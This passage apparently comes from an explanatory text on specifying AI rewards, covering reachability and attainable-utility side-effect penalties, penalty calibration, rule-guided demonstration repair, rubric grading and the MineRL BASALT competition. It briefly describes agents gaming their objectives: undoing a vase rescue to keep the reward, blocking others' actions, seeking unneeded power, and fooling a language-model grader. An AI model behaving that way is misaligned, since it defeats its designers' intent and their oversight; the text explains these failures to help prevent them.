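d = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The agent's reward falls by β × d, where β is now the weight of the penalty.

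Suppose a state in the vase room records only the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. The vase is whole in half of all states, and breaking it makes those states permanently unreachable, so d is 0.5. If R ignores how long a journey takes, walking adds no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. The direct route now scores 4 − 0.5β and the detour still scores 2, so the robot takes the detour once β exceeds 4, without anyone having to specify a preference about vases.

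The weakness is that the same calculation can penalize trivial changes as heavily as serious ones. If the state also records whether a dead leaf on the floor is intact, crushing the leaf also makes half the states unreachable, so the robot will go as far out of its way for the leaf as for the vase. Unlike a simple test of whether the agent can return to its baseline, the measure does penalize breaking several vases more than breaking one. But with many vases in the room, the first one broken adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

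The baseline also matters. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by others. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for that step, and look ahead for delayed effects. This avoided both problems in small grids.

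*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions, instead of measuring which states it can reach. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly chosen reward functions were enough to prevent side effects in simple environments. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring abilities its task doesn't require.

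Both penalties depend on a weight, which must be high enough to prevent the damage but not so high that the agent avoids useful work with permanent effects, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the weight while the agent operates, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes some of the guesswork, but a person or another system still has to recognise which outcomes are undesirable.

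### Written rules and rubrics

People can also state some preferences directly. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) uses formal rules to correct flawed demonstrations before training. A rule might require a robot to reach any two of three goals and never touch an obstacle. When a recorded path breaks a rule, an optimiser looks for a nearby path that obeys it. The robot then trains on a score for how well it satisfies the rules, plus guidance for staying near the repaired paths. On navigation tasks with obstacles, this method matched or beat rewards written by experts and incurred much lower obstacle penalties.

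The demonstrations make learning faster, but they can't add a preference that the rules omit. Puranic and colleagues add their hints in a form that leaves the best policies unchanged, which is normally useful because poor hints then can't make a fully trained agent behave worse. In the vase room, the hints along any route cancel except for the values at its two ends, so both routes receive the same total from them. If the rules don't cover the vase, the direct route still scores higher, however many people walked round the vase.

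A *rubric* does a similar job for tasks too loosely defined for formal rules. It lists weighted criteria in ordinary language, and a language model scores an answer against them. A rubric for medical advice might give 5 points for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for plain wording, so an answer that only omits when to see a doctor earns 7. The designer doesn't need to find a sensor or formula for "plain wording". But a rubric is still a hand-written reward that gives zero weight to anything its author forgot, and it adds the risk that the agent learns to fool the language model scoring it.

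These sources are easier to combine than the separate literatures suggest. The MineRL BASALT competition, first held in 2021, set tasks in Minecraft, such as finding a cave and building a house in a village. Entrants received a short description of each task and recordings of human players, but no reward function, and human judges compared the results. That year's winning entry learned to move around by imitating the players, recognised what was on the screen using a classifier trained on human labels, and used hand-written rules to decide what to do next.
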